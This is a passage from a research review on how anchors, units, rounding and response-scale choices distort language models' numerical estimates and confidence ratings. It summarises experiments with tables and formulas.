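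Owusu and Feldman also compared models at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and some distil it by training it on a stronger model's output. Across models, certainty predicted resistance to anchors more reliably after either kind of training than in the base models. That makes certainty a more useful warning sign in the models people use, but it doesn't mean that training weakens anchoring.

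*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* suggests that instruction training can even strengthen the pull. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman expressed each shift as a share of the range of possible answers, which ran from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the downward and upward shifts gives roughly an anchoring index. For Qwen2.5-7B, this index rose from 0.25 in the base model to 0.34 after instruction training. For Llama-3.1-8B, it barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.09.

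High anchors had more effect than low ones in nearly all of Owusu and Feldman's comparisons. In the instruction-trained models, high anchors raised the average answer in 78–86% of cases, but low anchors reduced it in only 50–64%, which is not much better than chance. Some of the change after low anchors was therefore instability rather than a pull towards the anchor. The findings held when the researchers extended the set to 99 questions, but the study covered only six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used a fixed list of answers that always included the anchors.

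### Prices and earlier scores

Anchors in ordinary use are rarely random. They usually look like evidence, and sometimes they are. For example, a user may mention a price while asking what something is worth, or a program may pass one model's score to another.

When people negotiate a price, the first offer can shape the final price. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models negotiate and instructed the selling model to use an anchor. They found that anchors influenced the models much as they influence people. According to Jhang, the effect was weaker in reasoning models, which agrees with the SynAnchors results.

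A seller's first offer is evidence of what the seller hopes to get, but the seller also chooses it to influence the buyer. A model negotiating as the buyer may therefore have good reason to bid higher after an offer of 900 dollars, but that is not a reason to think the item is worth more. Anyone who wants a valuation should check whether the model's estimate of the item's worth changed, which the final sale price doesn't show.

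Earlier scores matter because companies now use language models to judge other models' work, and a judge that sends a draft back for revision may see its own first score when it rates the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how an earlier score affects the next one. The researchers took 20 texts of moderate to good quality and had eight models rate each one from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Others also labelled the text a revision and included the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it carried no information about the text. Of 192,000 attempted ratings, 185,271 were usable.

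| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 pp |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 pp |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 pp |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 pp |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 pp |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 pp |

The stronger models were no less affected here. The two largest drops came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 moved about as much as the smallest Llama model. The drop averaged about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews. Texts that started between 3.0 and 4.5 also lost 0.23 points on average, so the drop doesn't seem to come only from texts with nearly perfect scores, which had little room to move except down.

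The experiment does not show how much of this came from the number itself, because a judge may also mark a text down for being a second or third attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a single piece of creative writing. The average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27 points, an anchoring index of 0.27. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have reacted mainly to the presence of a failing score on the creative piece, and also to the size of the score on the summary.

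The same paper reports a test on 441 messages from a real system that checks marketing campaigns against its rules. An older classifier had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had supplied the correct labels. Of the 222 messages the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% correctly when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On the 219 messages the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a wrong label in place of the correct one.

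Showing only wrong labels makes the influence look more harmful than it would be in practice. The old classifier was right on 49.7% of all the messages. GPT-4.1's own accuracy, calculated from the two results without a label, was 48.8%. The old label was therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's judgement, and a careful judge would have given it some weight. But a judge that follows earlier labels is no longer an independent check on them, because agreement that comes from copying adds no new evidence.

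### Example figures in the prompt

People who want an answer in a particular format often include a sample, such as "Probability: 70%", or a worked example with a number in it. That number has the right unit and a plausible size, and it appears where the model will put its own answer. A slot machine's number has none of these features, so there is good reason to suspect that sample answers pull estimates at least as strongly. The experiments with slot machines and random generators don't test this directly.

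The closest evidence comes from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), which asks models to find the mistakes in four-sentence essay passages that annotators have already marked up. The prompt contains the same number that the model's count is scored against, so a model that repeats it gets the count right without finding any errors. The paper reports that such numbers distort the scores, which means a model can score well on this kind of test by anchoring on the number rather than by detecting errors.

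Jhang offers a second clue from a set of word problems that each required the model to combine three percentages into a new one. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B's answer matched one of the three original percentages in 14 of 32 cases, while gpt-oss-120b's never did. Jhang warns that a match alone does not prove copying, and some matches may be coincidences or calculation errors. Still, a weak model that often returns a number from the problem could also return one from a worked example, which is even less relevant to the question.

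Jhang's own answer template avoids the issue by using the letters "NN" instead of a number. Anyone can test whether a template affects their results by asking the same questions with a low sample number, a high one and letters. If answers differ more between the low and high samples than between repeated runs of the same prompt, the sample is acting as an anchor.

### Which part of the prompt matters

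Comparing high and low anchors shows that the anchor affects the estimate, but not how it combines with the rest of the prompt. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) splits the prompt into four parts: a scene such as a spinning wheel, the comparison question, the final question and the anchor. It then computes the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for each of the 16 possible combinations of these parts, from an empty prompt to the full one.

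The anchor's contribution to an answer is then the average change in the logarithm of that answer's probability when the anchor joins each of the eight combinations of the other parts:

contribution = (1/8) × Σ [log p(answer, with anchor) − log p(answer, without anchor)]

This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring how much power each member has in a vote. Valencia-Clavijo applied it to six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, using variations on the United Nations question with anchors 55 points apart. With anchors of 10 and 65, the estimates typically differed by 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The original human experiment found a difference of 20 points, an index of 0.36, but it used a single question.

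The high anchor raised the estimate in most of the trials, but it didn't always contribute more than the low one. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates often went up while the anchor's average contribution went down. This may be because the measure averages the contribution over all 101 answers. The average rises if the anchor makes every percentage more likely as a continuation of the text, but an equal rise for every answer doesn't change the estimate. Measuring the contribution to each answer separately would better show the direction of the pull.

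Removing parts of a prompt also produces odd text, such as a number with no question, and the average includes the model's responses to these fragments. Valencia-Clavijo notes that the method describes the influence of each part of the input but does not explain what happens inside the model.

### Where in the network the anchor acts

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's activation, which is a list of numbers. Attention modules move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward modules then process each token separately. Activation patching is a way to find which activations matter for an answer.

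The researcher first runs the model on the original prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer. A third run uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves back towards the original, that activation carried information the answer depended on. Huang and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B for ten questions on which anchors had already shifted the model's estimate.

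In the attention modules, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but only in the layers before the middle of the network. The model's own reply to the comparison question hardly influenced the estimate. In the feed-forward modules, the anchor mattered less than the subject of the final question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect, occurring while the model is still combining tokens into basic meanings.

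The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because restoring the activation at the anchor's own position could do nothing even if the anchor still affects the estimate. Attention moves information forward, so by the middle layers the anchor's influence may already have passed to the tokens where the model computes its answer. Ten questions in one model are also too few to establish whether the pattern is general.

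*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* examines the connections between modules instead of the modules alone. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman turned 100 questions into multiple-choice problems with nine answers and put a sentence giving a number from a slot machine before each one. In the control version, they replaced that number with a row of X's of the same token length. They measured how much the anchor reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the anchor's answer.

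Testing every connection separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated each one's importance from how much it changed between the two versions and how sensitive the preference was to that change. They kept the most important connections at their unanchored values and set the rest to their anchored values. If this restored the preference for the correct answer, the selected connections formed a circuit, meaning a set that carried most of the anchor's effect.

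Circuits of connections worked much better than circuits of whole modules. On a score that approaches 1 when a small circuit can restore the preference, the best method for connections reached 0.92 to 0.97, while the methods for modules reached 0.36 to 0.71. So the effect does not appear to come from a few biased modules that someone could remove. Within a model, the circuits for high and low anchors shared about two-thirds of their connections, and each worked almost as well for the other kind of anchor.

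In Llama, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier part of the network, which fits what Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model. In Qwen, they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not an early-layer effect in every model.

The circuits also changed with training. When the researchers kept 5% of the connections, the base Qwen model's own circuit for low anchors restored 92% of the preference, while a circuit of the same size from the instruction-trained version restored 29%. Anyone blocking anchoring by changing particular connections would have to find them again after further training.

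A circuit shows which connections carry the effect but not what they compute, so it can't show whether an anchor changes which facts the model uses or only how the model turns an unchanged estimate into an answer. The measure also fits some models better than others. In the instruction-trained Llama model, it had a correlation of only 0.18 with how far high anchors moved the average answer.

The effect also depended on the number of options. With nine options, low anchors lowered the instruction-trained Qwen model's average answer and high anchors raised it on 66% of the questions, but with two options this happened on only 2%. Across the four models, the pattern became stable only when there were at least about five to seven options. A circuit found with nine lettered options may therefore not explain anchoring when a model writes its estimate freely.

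## Units: when the same quantity is written or requested differently

People can change the units of the facts in a question or the units of the answer they ask for. For example, they can give a board's length as 330 centimetres instead of 3.3 metres, or ask for the total length in centimetres instead of metres. Researchers have tested the first change carefully, mostly on arithmetic. They have tested the second much less, and hardly at all on the uncertain quantities that people most often want estimates of.

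### Facts in another unit

Early studies tested whether models could relate units at all. *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (2021) tested whether models could tell that 5 hours is less than 350 minutes but more than 250. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that models converted reliably between numbers and English text, but less reliably when the text was Chinese.

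Atta-Duncan measured how writing quantities in a different form affects models' accuracy. Each of the 3,600 problems had an original wording and at least one rewritten version that used a converted unit, a fraction, a percentage, a number word or scientific notation. The rewriting changed only how the facts were stated, and the question always asked for the answer in the same unit. The table shows how often each model got the original right, how often it got every version right, and how converting the units affected its accuracy. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3.5-9B are the same model stored at different precision.

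| Model | Original correct | All versions correct | Loss | Change on converted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 3.0 pp | +0.3 pp |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 94.2% | 5.3 pp | +0.4 pp |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 93.5% | 6.0 pp | +0.2 pp |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.6% | 98.1% | 1.5 pp | −2.6 pp |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 12.1 pp | −28.1 pp |

Some of this loss comes from the counting rule, because a problem with several versions gives a model several chances to fail. Problems had 2.4 versions on average. If Qwen3.5-9B had failed on each version as rarely as it did on the originals, it would have got all versions right on nearly 99% of problems, but it did so on only about 94%.

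The models differed in which rewrites they had trouble with. Converted units did not lower the Qwen models' scores, but fractions lowered them by 6 to 8 points. Scientific notation lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by about 10 points, mostly because its replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Percentages and number words made little difference to any model's score.

Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% on the problems with converted units. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10 (96 answers), 100 (70) or 1,000 (99). One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

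These errors were concentrated in two of the four kinds of problem with converted units. Mistral was right on only 44% of problems that multiplied a length and 61% of those that asked for a fraction of a capacity, but on 98% of those that combined volumes. The 28-point loss is therefore not a general failure rate for unit conversion. Mistral's typical reply to a converted problem was only 11 tokens long, while the Qwen models typically wrote 168 to 205 tokens, which gave them room to work through a conversion. That may explain the difference in the models' results, but Atta-Duncan did not vary reply length.

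Most of the apparent failures on scientific notation were errors by the program that read the answers. It first marked 4,260 of the 5,000 answers to these problems as failures, but 4,017 of those (94%) contained the right value. Most of the rest had no readable answer, and only 31 gave a wrong number. Mistral's unit errors were real, since "3630 meters" is easy to read but wrong. A format check can therefore reject right answers and miss errors like Mistral's.

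All five systems were open models with reasoning turned off or set low. Newer commercial models also struggle with units under similar settings. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to calculate the tonnes of carbon in a hectare of soil from an equation in the prompt:

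carbon = concentration × density × depth × (1 − stone fraction) × 0.1

The factor of 0.1 is correct only if the concentration is in grams per kilogram, the density in grams per cubic centimetre and the depth in centimetres. With values of 20, 1.3 and 10 and no stones, the answer is 26 tonnes. If the prompt gives the depth as 0.1 metres and the model doesn't convert it to centimetres, it gets 0.26 tonnes. Six of the seven models were highly accurate on stone-free soil when the prompt used the equation's units. Accuracy fell when the prompt gave one input, or asked for the answer, in another unit. The published comparison combines these two kinds of change, so it doesn't show which reduced accuracy more.

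The unit can also change partway through a solution. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. In some, they had converted a correct intermediate result to another unit, for example from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the conversion and 94.8% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 points, GPT 5.2 lost 8 and the small Ministral 3B lost 33. Each model completed only 100 of these problems, so the smaller losses could be chance. Some of the failures may also not be mistakes, because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, and a correct answer given in seconds might not match the expected number of minutes.

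Conversions also go wrong when a model and a program share the work. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to read values from published graphs. One graph showed the square of the quantity the system needed. The model and the program could both take the square root, and sometimes neither did, which made correctly read values wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. The developers then had the model report the values as plotted and name the quantity, and left the conversion to the program. The error for that graph fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%.

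### Two rough cues in place of a conversion

Mistral's "3630 meters" pairs a correctly calculated number with the wrong unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how models combine numbers and units when they compare quantities. They asked seven Qwen and Olmo models (4 to 32 billion parameters) questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger.

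One way to answer is to convert 110 cm to 1.1 m and compare it with 1.2 m. The same comparison can be split into a part for the numbers and a part for the units, using base-10 logarithms and the size of each unit in metres:

margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The number part is positive because 110 is greater than 1.2, and the unit part is negative because a centimetre is shorter than a metre. Their sum is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is larger. Because the two parts nearly cancel, a model has to estimate both almost exactly to pick the larger length.

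In every model, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell as the margin approached zero. A model that converted both quantities imprecisely would show the same pattern, so Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer and tested what best predicted that preference. In close comparisons of metric lengths, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in the Qwen3-4B base model's preferences, and the two converted lengths explained about 3%. Which number was larger and which unit was larger, alone, explained 76%.

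Some of the contrast is to be expected, because the margin hardly varies among close comparisons and so can't explain much. But the 76% is strong evidence that the model relies on rough cues, such as which number or unit is larger. These cues fail on close comparisons because they can be the same when the right answers differ. For example, 110 cm and 130 cm both have a larger number and a smaller unit than 1.2 m, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer.

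The researchers also took the parts of the model's internal state that tracked the number difference and the unit difference, and replaced them with values from other questions. This changed the answer in the predicted direction more reliably than replacing the parts that tracked the converted quantities. The two cues therefore influence the answer, although Sasaki and colleagues accept that a model may also do exact conversions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model they examined, often wrote out a correct conversion before it answered. On easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was much larger.

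### Answers in another unit

The closest direct test of how the requested unit affects answers is *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025). Bui, Park and colleagues asked seven open models for countries' GDP per person, food prices and distances between cities. These figures are on record, but the models could reproduce them only roughly, so the answers were partly estimates.

When a question didn't specify a unit, the models gave 80% of GDP figures in US dollars and 73% of distances between American cities in miles. They always gave food prices per kilogram for countries that use kilograms and per pound for the United States.

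The researchers then requested particular units, converted the answers back and calculated the average percentage error, counting any error above 100% as 100%. The model's usual unit gave the lowest average error in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. For countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B had an average error of 43% when asked for food prices per kilogram and 71% when asked for prices per pound. For distances outside the United States, its average error was 25% in kilometres and only 4 percentage points higher in miles.

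Ignoring the unit would cause large errors in both cases. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so a model that gives the price per kilogram as the price per pound is 120% too high. A model that gives the number of kilometres as miles is 61% too high. Llama must therefore have converted most distances reasonably well or learned them in both units. We can't tell from the scores whether the models' answers were mostly too high or too low, so we can't work out how much of the conversion they missed. Zimmerman's egg experiment measured this for people.

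Asking in another language did not remove the problem. When the question was in Korean, Llama scored 38 points lower on GDP in won than in dollars. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the loss in the largest models, which recalled the figure in their usual unit and then converted it. So without such reasoning, the models often had the knowledge but failed at the conversion. Reasoning made the replies longer, and asking for GDP in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more than asking in dollars. Current models that reason before every reply may already convert this way without a special prompt, but these experiments are too old to show whether they do.

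Beyond this study, there is little evidence, and no published experiment seems to have asked language models for the same uncertain duration once in minutes and once in hours. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had three recent models forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, but always in minutes. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, although the median times they actually took were 13, 10 and 6 minutes. Fifteen is a common number of minutes to give, but 0.25 is an unusual number of hours, so asking for hours might well have produced different forecasts.

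*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked for estimates in seconds but gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as sample answers. The model could therefore choose its own unit, and the samples could act as anchors. There also seem to be no direct tests of whether estimates change when a sum of money is requested in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, or a rate per year instead of per day.

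Studies of uncertain quantities often try to prevent unit errors instead of measuring them. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tests models' estimates of real-world quantities, and one of its prompts tells them to pay close attention to units. The researchers left out Llama 3 8B because unit mistakes made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. This keeps unit mistakes from dominating the results, but the results then cannot show how often the unit affects an estimate.

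### How rounding can look like a unit effect

Language models often give round numbers, both when they state their confidence and when they answer other questions. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models how to divide up an investment. Between 89% and 100% of the percentages they gave were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected if they had used all whole numbers equally often. Access to web search reduced the share to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family.

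Models' preference for round numbers depends on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models avoid round numbers when they can pick any number. For estimates, though, rounding alone can make the answer depend on the unit.

Suppose a model's internal estimate for a job is 100 minutes. If asked for hours, it rounds to a whole number and writes "2 hours". If asked for minutes, it rounds to the nearest half hour and writes "90 minutes". The answers differ by 30 minutes even though they come from the same estimate. If the model ignored the unit and wrote the same number both times, one answer would be 60 times the other. On a logarithmic scale, the difference from rounding is about 7% of that error (ln(120/90)/ln(60) = 0.07).

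Repeating the question can help, depending on how the researcher combines the answers. In the next example, the model's internal estimate varies across five samples.

| Internal estimate | Answer in hours | Answer in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 1 | 60 |
| 85 minutes | 1 | 90 |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 90 |
| 115 minutes | 2 | 120 |
| 130 minutes | 2 | 120 |
| **Median** | **2 hours (120 minutes)** | **90 minutes** |
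| **Mean** | **1.6 hours (96 minutes)** | **96 minutes** |

The medians still differ by 30 minutes, but the means agree. If the internal estimate were exactly 100 minutes in every sample, the means would differ by 30 minutes too. Likewise, when averaging over many tasks, the model rounds up about as often as down if the task lengths vary enough, but if they are all close to 100 minutes, every error goes in the same direction.

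Rounding can badly distort quantities that are small relative to the unit. A 20-minute job rounds to zero hours, and a model that avoids writing zero may say 1 hour, which is three times the actual length. A rate of 50 failures a year is about 0.137 a day, and a model that rounds this to 0.1 a day has reduced the estimate to about 37 a year.

A test of how the requested unit affects a model's answer therefore has to allow for rounding. Under the rounding rules in this example, rounding alone can produce a gap of up to 30 minutes, so only a larger gap could be evidence that the unit changed the model's belief.

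### From exact arithmetic to uncertain estimates

Mistral's most striking errors could also happen with estimates. In the board problem it finished the calculation and then attached the wrong unit, and a model could similarly estimate 90 minutes and then write "90 hours". The mistake is harder to catch in an estimate than in arithmetic because there may be no exact answer to check it against. Few people would believe a small repair takes 90 hours, but a project cost that is wrong by a factor of ten can look plausible.

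The number and unit cues could matter when an estimate has to meet a limit. For example, a 110-minute job is as close to a 2-hour limit as 110 cm is to 1.2 m, with the same margin of −0.04. Sasaki and colleagues' result makes errors with times likely, but they tested only lengths and masses. Their result also provides little evidence about how a model produces an estimate.

The error rates for arithmetic do not apply to forecasts. Forecasts could vary more between units, because there is no set calculation to make the answers agree. On the other hand, a question that asks for a duration in hours may not require any conversion, because the model can estimate in hours from the start. The advantage of a usual unit may not apply either, because a model can have learned the price of rice per kilogram but not the length of a new software project.

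The unit in an estimation question can also hint at the answer, as a response scale can. Someone who asks how many days a repair will take probably doesn't expect it to take 20 minutes, so a model may have good reason to give a longer estimate in days than in minutes. Researchers could test this by telling the model that they picked the unit at random. If the estimates in days and minutes still differed by more than rounding could explain, the unit itself would be distorting them.

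## Response scales: endpoints, step size and labels

Most prompts that ask for a model's confidence use a scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested whether this choice matters by having six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number. In every prompt, the lowest number meant "no confidence at all" and the highest meant "absolute certainty", and only these two numbers changed.

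On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions. The most common value was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for the two Llama 4 models. The models were right less often than these values implied. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those where it wrote 95.

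At least 89% of each model's confidence scores were multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers occur in training text. In two of the models, they examined the most likely tokens for the confidence score, and multiples of five held more than 90% of the probability. The preference therefore exists before the software picks a token, but this doesn't show what caused it.

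### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence number is useful if the model gives higher numbers to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Dai and Wang measure this with meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which comes from psychologists' research on how well people can tell a signal from noise. The researcher chooses a cut-off and counts every number above it as high confidence. H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence:

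meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. If a model has high confidence in 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, its meta-d′ is 0.84. If the share for wrong answers falls to 30%, its meta-d′ rises to 1.37. A meta-d′ of 0 means confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

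Dai and Wang compared five scales after converting every answer to a number between 0 and 1. The table shows which answers count as high confidence under cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, and the average meta-d′ for seven models (the original six and the older Llama-3-8B).

| Scale | Step | High confidence, cut-off 0.9 | High confidence, cut-off 0.95 | Average meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 20 pp | 5 | 5 | 1.34 |
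| 0–10 | 10 pp | 10 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 0–20 | 5 pp | 19–20 | 20 | 1.59 |
| 0–50 | 2 pp | 46–50 | 48–50 | 1.49 |
| 0–100 | 1 pp | 91–100 | 96–100 | 1.51 |

All seven models did better on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, and worst on 0–5. The share of questions they got right stayed within one percentage point, so the scale affected their confidence and not their answers.

The improvement is small. If a model has high confidence in half of its wrong answers, a meta-d′ of 1.51 means it has high confidence in 93.4% of its right answers. At 1.59, that share is 94.4%.

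It also can't come from finer steps, because the 21 values on the 0–20 scale match the multiples of five that the models already preferred on the 0–100 scale. Instead, the models used more of the available values. On the general knowledge questions, the variety in GPT-5.2's answers rose from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven. On the 0–100 scale, it could have written 85 or 90 but most often wrote 95. On the 0–20 scale, these three values become 17, 18 and 19. None of them is a round number, which may have made the model less likely to settle on one.

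Part of the advantage may also come from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, an answer of 9 on the 0–10 scale counts as low confidence, while 19 on the 0–20 scale counts as high. These models put most of their answers on three values, so moving the cut-off past one of those values can change the result a lot. The choice of cut-off wouldn't matter if confidence followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A measure that doesn't need a cut-off is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Dai and Wang give it for the 0–100 scale but do not use it to compare scales.

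They also report that the 0–20 scale improved calibration. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. With equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's average gap on general knowledge was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the gaps were 0.051 and 0.048. Most of the apparent improvement therefore depends on how the clustered answers fall into the bins. The same was true of the larger Llama 4 model.

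### Moving the endpoints

To compare answers from scales that don't start at zero, Dai and Wang use this conversion:

converted answer = (answer − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Rescaling answers to run from 0 to 1 turns a 90 on a 0–100 scale into 0.90, and a 90 on a 60–100 scale into (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75. A model that would write 90 on the first scale should therefore write 96 on the second, which also becomes 0.90.

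Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale to 20, 40 and 60, and measured what share of the scale the middle 90% of a model's answers covered. That share stays the same if the model correctly converts its confidence to the new scale, but rises if the model keeps writing the same numbers, because the same spread takes up more of a shorter scale.

On the scale from 20 to 100, the percentage of the scale that answers covered rose slightly for several models, which Dai and Wang interpret as a sign of partial adaptation. But the percentage would also rise if the models didn't adapt at all, because the scale is shorter. Gemini's answers covered 6.9 points of the 0–100 scale, or 6.9%. The same 6.9 points would be 8.6% of the 20–100 scale, which is 80 points long, and 8.6% is what Gemini's answers covered.

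On the scale from 60 to 100, the models changed their numbers but did not convert them correctly. GPT-5.2's answers covered 12.4 points on the 0–100 scale, so they should have covered about 5 points on the new scale, but they covered only 2.9. The other models' answers were also too close together.

Confidence then became less informative. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 1.22 to 0.85. The cut-off for high confidence may account for some of this. It is a converted value of 0.9, which is 96 on the shorter scale, so an answer of 95 no longer counts. But calibration, which doesn't use this cut-off, also got worse for every model. GPT-5.2's average calibration gap rose from 0.08 to 0.16.

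The models also preferred round numbers on scales with unusual endpoints. On ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86, 69% to 83% of answers were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if the models had used every value equally often. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of answers, depending on the model, were well outside the range. Such answers are unusable because a confidence of 45 has no clear meaning on a scale that ends at 38.

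Even replacing 100 with 97 slightly reduced meta-d′ in all six models, which Dai and Wang take as evidence that 100 is a particularly strong anchor. The cut-off between low and high confidence could also explain the drop. An answer of 90 is exactly 0.90 on the 0–100 scale, which counts as low confidence, but 0.93 on the 0–97 scale, which counts as high. Since 90 was the Llama 4 models' most common answer, this change could reclassify a large share of their answers.

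### Smaller scales on problems with a known answer

A model's confidence in a single answer has no correct value to compare it with. Jhang tested scales on probability problems that do. Suppose 10% of a factory's parts are faulty, and a test flags 80% of the faulty parts and 20% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged part is faulty:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08/0.26 = 30.8%

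The correct answer is 30.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 4 on a scale from 0 to 13. A model that repeats the test's detection rate would write 80 on the first scale. On the second, where 80 is out of range, it could make the same mistake by writing 10.4, which is 80% of 13.

Jhang compared scales ending at 100, 13 and 15 in an experiment with four models, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. When the problems gave their figures as percentages, 40 of 128 answers on the 0–100 scale repeated a number from the problem, compared with one answer on one of the smaller scales and two on the other. But after Jhang converted the answers to percentages, the scale made no significant difference to how often they matched a figure in the problem. The smaller scales therefore led models to repeat the same digits less often, but there is no evidence that they led models to give the same value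 less often.

The smaller scales also made the answers less accurate. When the problem gave percentages, the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points on both scales. When it gave counts, such as cases out of a total, the error rose by 8.2 points on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 on the 0–15 scale. Rounding to whole numbers can't explain this, because it adds at most 3.8 points to an error on a 0–13 scale. A more likely cause is that the model has to work out a probability and then convert it to thirteenths. Models that don't reason first often fail at much simpler unit conversions.

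An earlier, exploratory experiment gave mixed results. Jhang asked five models eight such problems on each scale, in four ways, and allowed decimals. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had an average error below 0.5 points on every scale. The table shows the average errors of the other four models, in percentage points.

| Model | 0–7 | 0–13 | 0–23 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.5 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
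| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 21.4 | 27.3 | 32.9 |

Qwen3-8B copied less and was more accurate on the smaller scales, as one would expect if copying had caused its errors. Gemma became less accurate, and the other two barely changed. All five models also had to combine two groups' success rates into an overall rate, and all were most accurate at this on the 0–100 scale. The preregistered experiment is better evidence on the Bayesian problems, because it used twice as many of them and Jhang had specified the comparison beforehand.

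The two studies measure different things, so these results need not contradict the advantage of the 0–20 scale. Meta-d′ depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that wrote 12 (60%) for every right answer and 11 (55%) for every wrong one would separate them perfectly with a cut-off between the two, even though both numbers would be poor estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. Jhang measures how far each number is from the correct probability, so a model that separates the answers still scores badly if its numbers are wrong.

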